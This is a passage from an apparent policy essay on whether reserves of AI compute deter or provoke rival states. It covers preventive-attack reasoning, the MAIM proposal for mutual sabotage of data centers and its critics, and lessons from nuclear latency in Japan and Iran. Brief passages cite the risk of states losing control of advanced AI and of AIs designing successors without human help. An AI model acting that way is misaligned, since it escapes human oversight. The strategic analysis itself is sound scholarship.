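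A government can often wait for better evidence, which is an important reason for patience that the model leaves out. The government loses little by waiting if an attack would work as well next month as today. It is under real pressure to attack soon only if it thinks its chance of stopping the dash is shrinking.

Cold War strategists tried to control the equivalent of p. According to Schelling, they wanted preparations in a crisis to be invisible, to avoid alarming the enemy, but also visible enough for the enemy to see when there were none. He recalls that the consensus was to minimize mobilization in a crisis. Latent compute makes this difficult because it can contribute to a dash only once mobilized.

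### Whether governments would attack over AI

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to assess whether AI could lead to preventive war. They judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

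Their framework has four variables, which the AI company founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These correspond roughly to L, s, C and w in the model. The researchers found that attack was most likely if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expected rapid change and a lasting benefit from getting it first. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states may feel they have time to catch up. Gradual progress would therefore make both a dash and an attack less attractive.

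Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI may be able to attack more effectively and with less fear of retaliation, and it no longer has to wonder whether AGI is possible. Their conclusion supports Schelling's expectation that the most dangerous moment comes just after someone finishes first. A country's reserve of compute could therefore be in more danger from a rival that has won the race than from one that is losing it.

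RAND also ran a series of exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. People may be bolder in an exercise than they would be with real lives at stake, but the exercises suggest that a government's view of the technology could matter as much as its military position.

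Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would fight over superintelligence, partly because officials may dismiss it as science fiction. That reason is probably weakening. Their own article quotes President Trump saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government can believe AI matters enormously without believing a rival's data centers threaten its survival, but the gap between the two beliefs is shrinking.

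Their other reasons for doubt have held up better. An attack might fail to eliminate the rival's AI program, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". The second reason applies especially to latent compute, because a data center that serves ordinary customers looks harmless despite its military importance. A country that bombed one would have great trouble convincing its allies that it acted in self-defense. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, s is low and C is very high.

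Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same data centers and disagree about who was ahead. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. Both might then expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war. Even if such a war began over the island itself, it could give each side a reason and an opportunity to attack the other's compute.

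Delaney doubts that China is racing to superintelligence, as do Rendall and colleagues. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem skeptical that today's language models will lead there. Skeptics have little reason to attack American data centers. But Delaney expects China to watch American AI development closely, and thinks it will tend to see more danger when there is more. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could also start to race because Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

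The sharpest argument that such a race would provoke an attack comes from *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. Advocates of racing usually assume that the first country to reach superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, the paper argues, a rival also knows that losing the race would make its nuclear deterrent useless, so it has good reason to attack the leader's data centers and chip factories before the leader finishes.

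Attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. Suppose that the rival considers nuclear war as bad as losing the race, and ignores the other harms of fighting. In the model, it then attacks if p × s is greater than the probability that the attack escalates to nuclear war. If it is 80 percent sure of the dash and has an even chance of stopping it, it attacks when it estimates the risk of escalation at below 40 percent. That is a very high risk for a rational government to accept. However, s and the risk of escalation tend to rise together, since missiles are more likely than a mild cyberattack to stop the project but also more likely to lead to nuclear war.

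Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely because others could monitor the energy, construction, supply chains and researchers the project needed. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to make an attack unnecessary, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

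Tighter security does not solve the problem. The United States gains little by racing if China can steal its research, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. The extreme secrecy required would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should hold back. They call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it believes the other will show it. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. The example seems optimistic, because advocates of racing would say that a country that reaches superintelligence alone gets far more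 than 2. If it gets more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival no longer gives a country a reason to hold back.

Their argument is also about countries that are already racing, and it applies only partly to a country that could race but hasn't started. The third way to avoid war that they consider is for China to think it has a good chance of winning. They reject this because it requires an extremely close race. But a large reserve of Chinese compute could give China similar confidence while both countries' chips were still serving customers. If China knew it could match an American dash in time, it would have less reason to attack before one began.

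A country with a much smaller reserve would not have this confidence. It might fear that it could not respond in time once its rival began a dash. But attacking before then would mean starting a war over data centers doing ordinary work, against a rival that might never dash and could rebuild what it lost. With p low and C high, most governments would wait. They would be much more likely to attack in a crisis, if they saw their rival start to take chips away from its customers.

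## The case that vulnerable capacity keeps the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the danger of a rival attacking a dash could itself keep the peace. Each side can tolerate the other's large data centers because it could disable them if it had to. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack.

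### Sabotage in place of retaliation

A dash could give its owner a decisive advantage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also point to the danger that the owner would lose control of what it had built, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies. Rivals therefore have reason to fear a dash whether or not it goes to plan.

States also have the means to stop a rival's AI project, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that leading AI projects need data centers too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual sabotage to become the normal state of affairs whether or not anyone plans it, and they propose rules for it. States would tell one another which projects they would not tolerate.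 They would respond in steps, starting with mild and covert interference, to give the other side several chances to back down. They would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

This differs from nuclear deterrence mainly in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state under MAIM acts to stop the dash before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state that relies on sabotage doesn't need forces that could survive a surprise attack, because it acts before its rival has a decisive weapon. It also matters little whether the rival can identify the saboteur, since the project is ruined either way.

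A virtual nuclear arsenal also makes cheating futile, but countries need their own factories to match a cheat, whereas a saboteur needs none. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage an American dash, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. A country that relies on matching also needs its reserve of compute to survive an attack, while MAIM works only if the reserve would not survive.

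### Building compute and leaving it exposed

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States make AI chips at home, because American companies depend heavily on factories in Taiwan, which China might blockade or invade. It does not ask the country to build less, but it advises against fortifying data centers or making security so tight that another superpower could not get through it. This advice is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so left themselves open to retaliation. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM should therefore want data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and no attempt at the highest grade of cybersecurity.

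A country can have a great deal of compute and still leave it exposed, but at some point the quantity itself becomes a defense. Suppose a dash needs five large data centers. To prevent it, a rival has to disable two data centers if the country has six, but 26 if it has thirty. The threat of sabotage is much weaker in the second case, even though the country has not fortified anything. Making chips at home has a similar effect, because it removes one of the vulnerabilities that Hendrycks and Khoja count on and lets the country replace what it loses.

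The recommendation on security is also hard to carry out. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of this kind needs AI projects secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology, yet open enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage them. The range of security levels that meets both conditions may be narrow, and a company has little reason to stay within it, because its customers and insurers want the best protection available.

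MAIM's other aims add to the strain. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a summary of the strategy for general readers, lists "maintain strategic advantage" among its purposes. China might put up with an American lead as long as it could still stop a dash, but every data center that extends the lead also makes a dash harder to stop. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critical article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, one defender of MAIM accepts that states might have to agree to concentrate their compute and leave it unhardened. This would resolve the conflict, but both countries would have to give up the safety of dispersing their data centers.

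RAND's analysts mostly advise making compute capacity less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, as does Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium.

### Whether states would carry out the threat

Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman had already criticized MAIM in 2025, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Mazarr later summarized their case, the threat is not credible, partly because there are so many targets and partly because neither country is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

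Wildeford and Delaney make the comparison with MAD in more detail. They think nuclear deterrence works because an attack is unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to trace. In their view, it also works because the victim's weapons would survive the attack and reach their targets, nobody is likely to lose control of them, and both sides understand all of this. They find each of these features missing or doubtful in the case of AI.

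Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM as if it were a scheme of retaliation. They are right about some of the listed requirements. Sabotage can deny a state the advantage it seeks without being traced, and the saboteur doesn't have to absorb an attack first. The danger of losing control of an AI gives rivals another reason to intervene. But a government still has to notice a dash, recognize it as one and be able to stop it, and its rival has to believe that it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress this last requirement, arguing that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it.

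Fear of retaliation might also deter saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that the coercion begins with the bid for dominance.

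They cite the same American nuclear threat in their own defense. They argue that a vague threat can deter, because no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. This example seems to help their critics more. If fear of nuclear war has protected the power grid, it could protect data centers too. A government that thought it was about to lose its independence would accept greater risks, but it would first have to be convinced of that.

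Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

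The figures are one analyst's guesses, and the steps affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges. China is less likely to begin if it expects the United States to fight back. But an American government that expected the whole sequence might never visibly race, and deterrence would then succeed without any sabotage. Even so, the estimate seems useful because it shows that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

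### When to act

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion, their term for a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They choose it because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests this proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and explain where it is. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain, and the state must care about both. He thinks MAIM does worst on the conditions about the line. AI already speeds up AI research, and the speedup grows smoothly, so no single day marks the start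 of a recursion. By the time one is plainly under way, it may be too late to respond. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its data centers and training runs gradually, without giving China an obvious moment to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. Delaney gives a good example in support of this. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if it knew that no incursion would.

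Ambiguity about where the line is restrains a state that wants to test how far it can go. It is less helpful to the state making the threat, which still has to decide when to carry it out. It also gives little guidance to a country whose companies drift toward the line through ordinary business, as companies with a large reserve of compute might.

Inspections could help with all of this, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification. This solves the problem if espionage is fairly good from the start. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives reasons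 to doubt that it is.

### Whether losing the project is enough of a loss

Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state from a dash for superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues point out that the state ends up without superintelligence whether it gives up the dash or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

A short calculation shows when this is right. Let q be the probability that sabotage stops the dash, G the gain if the dash succeeds, K the cost of making the attempt, and X whatever else the sabotage destroys. The state gains by dashing when

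(1 − q)G > K + qX.

If K and X are both zero, the state should dash unless sabotage is certain to work, as Rehman and colleagues object. But latent compute earns money from ordinary customers, and a state that uses it for a dash puts that business at risk, which raises X above zero. Suppose G is 100 and K is 5. If X is zero, sabotage deters only when its chance of success is above 95 percent. If X is 30, a chance above about 73 percent is enough. The ordinary value of the data centers therefore makes sabotage a stronger deterrent, an advantage that MAIM would lack if dashes took place only in purpose-built laboratories.

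This advantage is small if superintelligence is worth as much as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. If G is 1,000, the chance of success has to exceed about 97 percent even when X is 30. Abecassis similarly objects that states will accept a high risk of failure if they think their survival is at stake, and that sabotage probably only slows them down. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. He concludes that a strong enough threat would have to include targets beyond AI, which would make it a threat of punishment and much more likely to escalate.

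Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to dash. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. Fortifying its data centers and refusing to talk would reveal its intentions.

Their point about delay is stronger if the saboteur also has compute in reserve. In the earlier example, the leader finishes 10 weeks before its rival and wins if it can exploit superintelligence within a month. Sabotage that delays the leader by seven weeks cuts its head start to three, which is too short. The saboteur only needs to slow the leader's dash until its own can catch up. But the leader could use sabotage too, and if both lost seven weeks, the head start would still be 10 weeks.

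### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues' most serious objection is that MAIM would make war more likely. They argue that each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. That gives a state developing superintelligence a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

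Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They say poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even without MAIM, and that gradual escalation and inspections should reduce the temptation. Their argument is reasonable but incomplete, because MAIM also recommends keeping data centers vulnerable, which has its own effect.

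In the earlier model of attack, a state with an even chance of stopping a dash attacked once it was more than 40 percent sure of one. If vulnerable data centers raised its chance of success to 90 percent, that threshold would fall to about 22 percent. Remote sites and a general acceptance of sabotage would also reduce the attacker's losses from an attack. If those losses fell by half, the threshold would drop to about 11 percent.

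MAIM therefore has to make governments much less suspicious of each other, or it will produce more attacks than it prevents. It might reduce suspicion, since a dash that is likely to fail is less tempting, and inspectors could settle some doubts. The attacks might also be less serious, because a government that began with mild interference could stop if it turned out to be wrong, whereas it could not take back a missile strike. But if data centers are hard to disable, as Mazarr wants, a false alarm is less likely to lead to any attack.

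### Whether the threat covers latent capacity

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about AI projects, not reserves of compute, so applying their proposal to latent capacity takes some inference. They would have states threaten a rival over what it does, rather than over the chips it owns. They also want states to coordinate so that nobody attacks a data center that merely serves consumers. On this reading, latent capacity is safe from attack as long as it does ordinary work, so its owner has a reason to let rivals see that it does.

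The boundary between attacking an active recursion and attacking reserve capacity may not hold. Hendrycks and colleagues call the sabotage preventive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption. An attack on a recursion already under way is closer to preemptive. An attack on a reserve that its owner might someday use would be preventive, and the argument from survival supports it much less well. But Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison with Iran suggests that latent capacity could be a target too, since Iran had no bomb when the United States struck its enrichment plants in June 2025.

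The threat does seem to cover latent capacity that its owner protects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation, and the commenter who defends MAIM suggests a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data center while it is still being built. A reserve hidden and hardened to match a rival's dash would therefore be a provocation under MAIM, even if its owner never intended to dash first.

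Unprotected reserves can also make a dash harder to stop once it begins. Wildeford and Delaney observe that a state that loses one data center could move its training to another. To stop the dash, the rival might have to disable the spare data centers as well, including many that were serving consumers when the crisis began. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage is feasible. A narrow threat may therefore fail against a country with a large reserve. Carrying out a threat broad enough to succeed would mean attacking much of that country's digital economy, and the country would probably respond as it would to any other major attack.

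Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Rivals could monitor that line more easily, and it would cover latent capacity directly. He accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI. A larger problem is that the United States and China already have huge data centers, so a threat against concentrated compute would have to start with existing facilities doing ordinary work. Few governments would risk a war over those. The two countries could negotiate a limit on compute, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it, and Hendrycks and Khoja allow that inspections might eventually support earlier lines.

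Any limit would need regular revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a deterrence regime to be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. These improvements reduce the number of data centers needed for a dash, so a reserve that is too small today might be large enough in a few years, even if its owner adds no chips.

The threat of sabotage is most convincing when a country keeps its latent compute in a few exposed places. If the reserve is large and scattered, sabotage can probably only delay the country, and a delay helps a rival most when the rival has enough compute to use the time. But such a rival also has less need for sabotage. Delaney lists China's confidence that it could quickly follow an American breakthrough as a reason to expect that China would not attack.

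## What nuclear latency shows and how far it applies to compute

Schell and his critics argued about a world without nuclear weapons, which has not existed since 1945. But dozens of countries have been able to make nuclear weapons while others had them, and most chose not to. Their history is the best available evidence on whether a latent capability deters rivals or provokes them. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, collected much of this evidence for his book *Influence without Arms* (2024). He concludes that latency can do either, depending largely on whether other countries believe the latent state is content to stay unarmed.

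### Deterring without a weapon

In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it had to do so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia." Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for extracting plutonium, but no bomb. Fuhrmann opens his book's first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, with this threat and distinguishes three ways such a threat might work.

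In deterrence by proliferation, a country threatens to acquire nuclear weapons, though not necessarily to use them. President Nasser of Egypt said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In deterrence by delayed attack, a country threatens to build a bomb once a war has started and then use it. Deterrence by doubt relies on an attacker's fear that the country may already have a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have one, although it did not. A threat to acquire weapons is the easiest of these to believe, but it frightens an enemy least.

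The time needed to build a bomb weakens all these threats, though it matters less if the enemy suspects that a bomb already exists. The enemy may not think far enough ahead to see the danger, or it may expect to win the war or wreck the nuclear program before there is a bomb. Its leader may also care little about harm that will fall on a successor. Iraq started a crash program after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a bomb by April 1991, but the coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait by the end of February.

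A country that carries out the threat may also face sanctions and lose allies. And the threat can backfire by persuading a rival to attack first or build its own weapons. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants.

Fuhrmann's main remedy for the delay in building a bomb is to have plants that can enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, because making these materials is the hardest part. Such plants also tend to belong to large programs with many sites, which are harder to destroy. A threat to build a bomb is easier to believe when the stakes are high. Nobody expected Japan to build one in response to Russian aircraft briefly entering its airspace in 2006, but the threat would be more believable if Japan were invaded.

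To avoid provoking its rivals, a latent country has to show restraint by convincing them that it will not build nuclear weapons unless they give it a reason. Otherwise the threat to build them is useless, since a rival that expects the weapons anyway gains nothing by behaving well. But a country that convinces everyone it has no bomb can no longer benefit from their doubt about whether it has one.

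### The statistical evidence

With research assistants and nuclear engineers, Fuhrmann tried to list every facility that had enriched uranium or extracted plutonium, from small laboratories to commercial factories. In a 2024 talk, also called *Influence Without Arms*, he put the total at about 250 sites in 33 countries. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, thirteen of these countries reached only partial latency, which means making gram quantities of either material in a laboratory. Ten reached full latency, the ability to make enough for at least one bomb, and ten more went on to build nuclear weapons.

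Fuhrmann also classified each program as restrained or unrestrained. As he explains in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025), a program is unrestrained if the country's leaders have decided to build a bomb, have made it a high priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. The Manhattan Project is an example. A country can consider building a bomb and still count as restrained.

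He then looked at pairs of rival countries between 1946 and 2010 to see what happened after one of them became latent. He measured how similarly the two voted at the United Nations, a standard indicator of whether countries want the same things in foreign policy, and compared how this changed over time with the change in similar pairs where neither country's status had changed. If the newly latent country had a restrained program, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar for at least the first six years. If it was racing for a bomb, their positions became 10 to 32 percent less similar.

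Fuhrmann also studied outcomes much closer to war than UN votes. *Reaping Rewards*, the book's main statistical chapter, covers fatal military disputes and international crises, and other chapters cover preventive attacks and arms races. Latent countries with restrained programs had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Latency deterred crises and conflict much less reliably for countries that were racing. Those countries also ran a significant risk of preventive attack and tended to set off arms races.

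Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, also political scientists, were more skeptical, concluding in 2017 that latency alone "provides few security benefits." The two conclusions may be compatible. Suppose that two thirds of latent countries are restrained and become 10 percent safer, while the rest are racing and become 20 percent less safe. The average effect would be zero, so a study that did not separate the two groups would find that latency made no difference.

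There are two reasons to be cautious about Fuhrmann's numbers. First, countries often race for a bomb because their relations with a rival are getting worse, so some of the deterioration he measures might have happened without any nuclear program. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of long-standing hostility but not of new hostility. Second, as Fuhrmann himself stresses, he could record what a latent country was doing but not what its rivals thought it was doing. Officials within a single government often disagree about what a rival is doing, as Israelis have about Iran. He therefore treats the statistics as secondary to his 20 case studies.

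### Being close to a bomb and being believed

Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if it comes with an implicit promise: "And if you stop I won't." In *Atomic Leverage*, Tristan Volpe (2017) argues that this promise gets harder to believe as a country gets closer to a bomb. The paper examines how South Korea, Japan and North Korea used their nuclear programs to win concessions from the United States. Japan, for instance, threatened to keep its civilian program free of restrictions while seeking the return of Okinawa. Countries were in the best position to bargain around the point where they became able to make the material for a bomb. With too little technology, they could not make the threat credible, and with too much, they could not convincingly promise to stop.

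Fuhrmann partly disagrees. He thinks a country deters better the closer it is to a bomb, as long as it can still show restraint. The disagreement may be partly about what the country wants. Volpe studied countries that wanted concessions from the United States, and a government that makes concessions in return for a promise of restraint needs to know the promise will last. A country that only wants to be left alone asks for less. But both scholars think a latent country has to reassure its rivals as well as threaten them, so a government that counts only its centrifuges, or its chips, is neglecting reassurance.

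### Japan

Japan is the most encouraging example. It has a large nuclear industry that can make bomb material, and in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it could build a crude weapon within a year. Nobody has attacked its plants. Japan has joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its facilities. According to Fuhrmann, everybody knows that Japan could build a bomb quickly, but nobody thinks it is racing to do so.

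Some Japanese officials believe that this position protects them, and others have invoked it on Japan's behalf. As vice president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), written after the attacks on Iran, Fuhrmann still ranks Japan, Germany and the Netherlands among the countries best placed to benefit from latency.

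It is hard to know how much of Japan's safety comes from latency. The United States has promised to defend Japan and keeps troops there, which would probably have deterred an attack even if Japan had no nuclear industry. The alliance also makes Japan's restraint easier to believe, because a country under American protection has less need for a bomb. So Japan is good evidence that rivals can live with a latent country for decades, but weaker evidence that latency deters them.

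### Iran

Iran had the technology, but its adversaries did not trust it to stop short of building a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks there is strong evidence that it was trying to build nuclear weapons in the late 1980s and 1990s, though its intentions after 2003 are debated. In 2015 it accepted close surveillance and limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, and Iran then moved steadily closer to a bomb. In April 2025 Fuhrmann wrote that Iran's difficulty was that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to get one. But he also thought Iran might be able to convince them that its program would survive an attack, since it could move and hide its equipment and uranium.

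Two months later Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had only just declared and which inspectors have never seen. American and Israeli intelligence estimates of the resulting delay ranged from a year or two to several years, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025).

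The uranium was harder to eliminate. In February 2026 the IAEA estimated that Isfahan held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, as Ynetnews reported in *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. With further enrichment, this would be enough for nine or ten weapons.

The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. Three months into the war, the IAEA's assessment of the program had barely changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. But the inspectors could not visit the sites they were assessing, so this doesn't prove that the new strikes achieved little. In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of every bombed plant. It told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed while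 it faced military threats, the Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran had also raised the possibility of enriching uranium to 90 percent, the level used in weapons, according to Stephen in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

Fuhrmann was therefore right that much of the program could survive, but that didn't deter an attack. Israel and the United States seem to have thought a delay was worth a war, and they attacked again when the first delay proved too short. The attacks also made reassurance harder by worsening the conflict between verification and survivability that troubled Mazarr. Inspectors could show that Iran isn't building a bomb, but they would also find out what is left to attack.

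*Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (Polish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) argues that the war seems to show that staying on the nuclear threshold is folly. Iran might have been safer with less uranium and more inspections, like Japan, or with a bomb, like North Korea, whose nuclear plants nobody has attacked since it tested one in 2006. Iran's leaders could object to the Japanese option that they tried reassurance in the 2015 nuclear deal and the United States withdrew from it.

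Trust is not the only difference between Iran and Japan. Iran had been in conflict with both of its attackers for decades, over much more than its nuclear program, and had no powerful ally willing to fight for it. The two cases fit Fuhrmann's theory, but they also fit the simpler theory that countries bomb enemies rather than friends. His statistics are useful here because they compare the same pairs of rivals before and after one gains nuclear latency.

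### Carrying the findings over to compute

Fuhrmann studies nuclear programs. Asked about AI after his talk, he said only that any technology that made a country less sure of its second strike would probably be destabilizing. Everything below is therefore an extrapolation from his findings and Volpe's.

A promise to match a rival's rush to build superintelligence most resembles deterrence by proliferation. Each side says, in effect, that it will build the technology if the other does. Fuhrmann argues that no other form of latent deterrence can stop a rival from arming, since nobody would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country just for building a bomb. His finding that countries able to build nuclear weapons discouraged their rivals from building them when they held back themselves is the best historical support for the view that matched compute deters.

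He notes that North Korea was an exception. It probably knew that its 2006 test would make South Korea want a bomb, but it cared more about the threat from the United States. Threats from third countries should be less of a problem between the United States and China, because each is the other's main competitor in AI.

#### Data centers earn money

An enrichment plant is expensive, and building one can damage a country's alliances. When South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant from France in the 1970s, the American ambassador wanted to warn it that its whole security relationship with the United States was at stake. A country that accepts both the expense and the risk to its alliances is probably serious about wanting the option of a bomb. Fuhrmann illustrates this with Argentina and Belgium, which would have needed about the same time to build a bomb in the early 1980s. Argentina was enriching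 uranium and worried its neighbors, while Belgium had closed its plutonium plant in 1974 and there is no sign that anyone worried about a Belgian bomb.

Compute is more like Belgium's industry than Argentina's. Because a data center pays for itself, owning one reveals very little about whether the government would use it for a dash. China could count every American chip and still doubt that a president would take them away from paying customers. This part of Fuhrmann's argument therefore does not apply to compute. A government could signal its willingness by, for instance, arranging in advance to take over data centers in an emergency and rehearsing how to do it. But a rival might see the rehearsal as preparation for a dash, which is the same dilemma Volpe describes.

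The same ambiguity also helps, because ordinary growth in compute should cause less alarm than growth in enrichment, at least while the chips are visibly used to serve customers. Few countries need their own enrichment plants, since they can buy reactor fuel abroad, so a new plant invites suspicion, whereas a company that buys more chips has an obvious commercial reason.

Fuhrmann's point about the cost of breaking out applies well to compute, since a breakout would take chips away from paying customers and nobody would expect one over a minor dispute. His argument that radiation protects nuclear plants does not apply. Governments hesitate to bomb a working reactor because it could contaminate a whole region, but data centers pose no such danger, and Iran has already attacked some of them.

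#### Chips lose value quickly

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so Japan could stop expanding its nuclear industry tomorrow and still be about as close to a bomb in ten years as it is today. Its restraint is easy to believe partly because it can stop expanding without losing the ability to build a bomb later.

Each generation of AI chips does more work for the same money and electricity, so a fleet that could match a rival's dash this year may be far too small in five years. A country therefore has to keep buying chips to stay able to respond, and its purchases look much like those of a country preparing to dash first. The improvement Fuhrmann found in relations between rivals lasted at least six years, longer than most AI chips stay competitive. His finding about restraint probably applies to compute only if rivals judge one another by how they use their chips rather than by how many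 they add.

Because chips age quickly, a country could reassure its rivals more convincingly by halting chip purchases than by halting plutonium production. Without new chips, it would lose much of its latent capacity within a few years, whereas it would keep any plutonium it had already made. But neither the United States nor China would want to be the only one to stop buying chips.

#### Compute gives power before a dash

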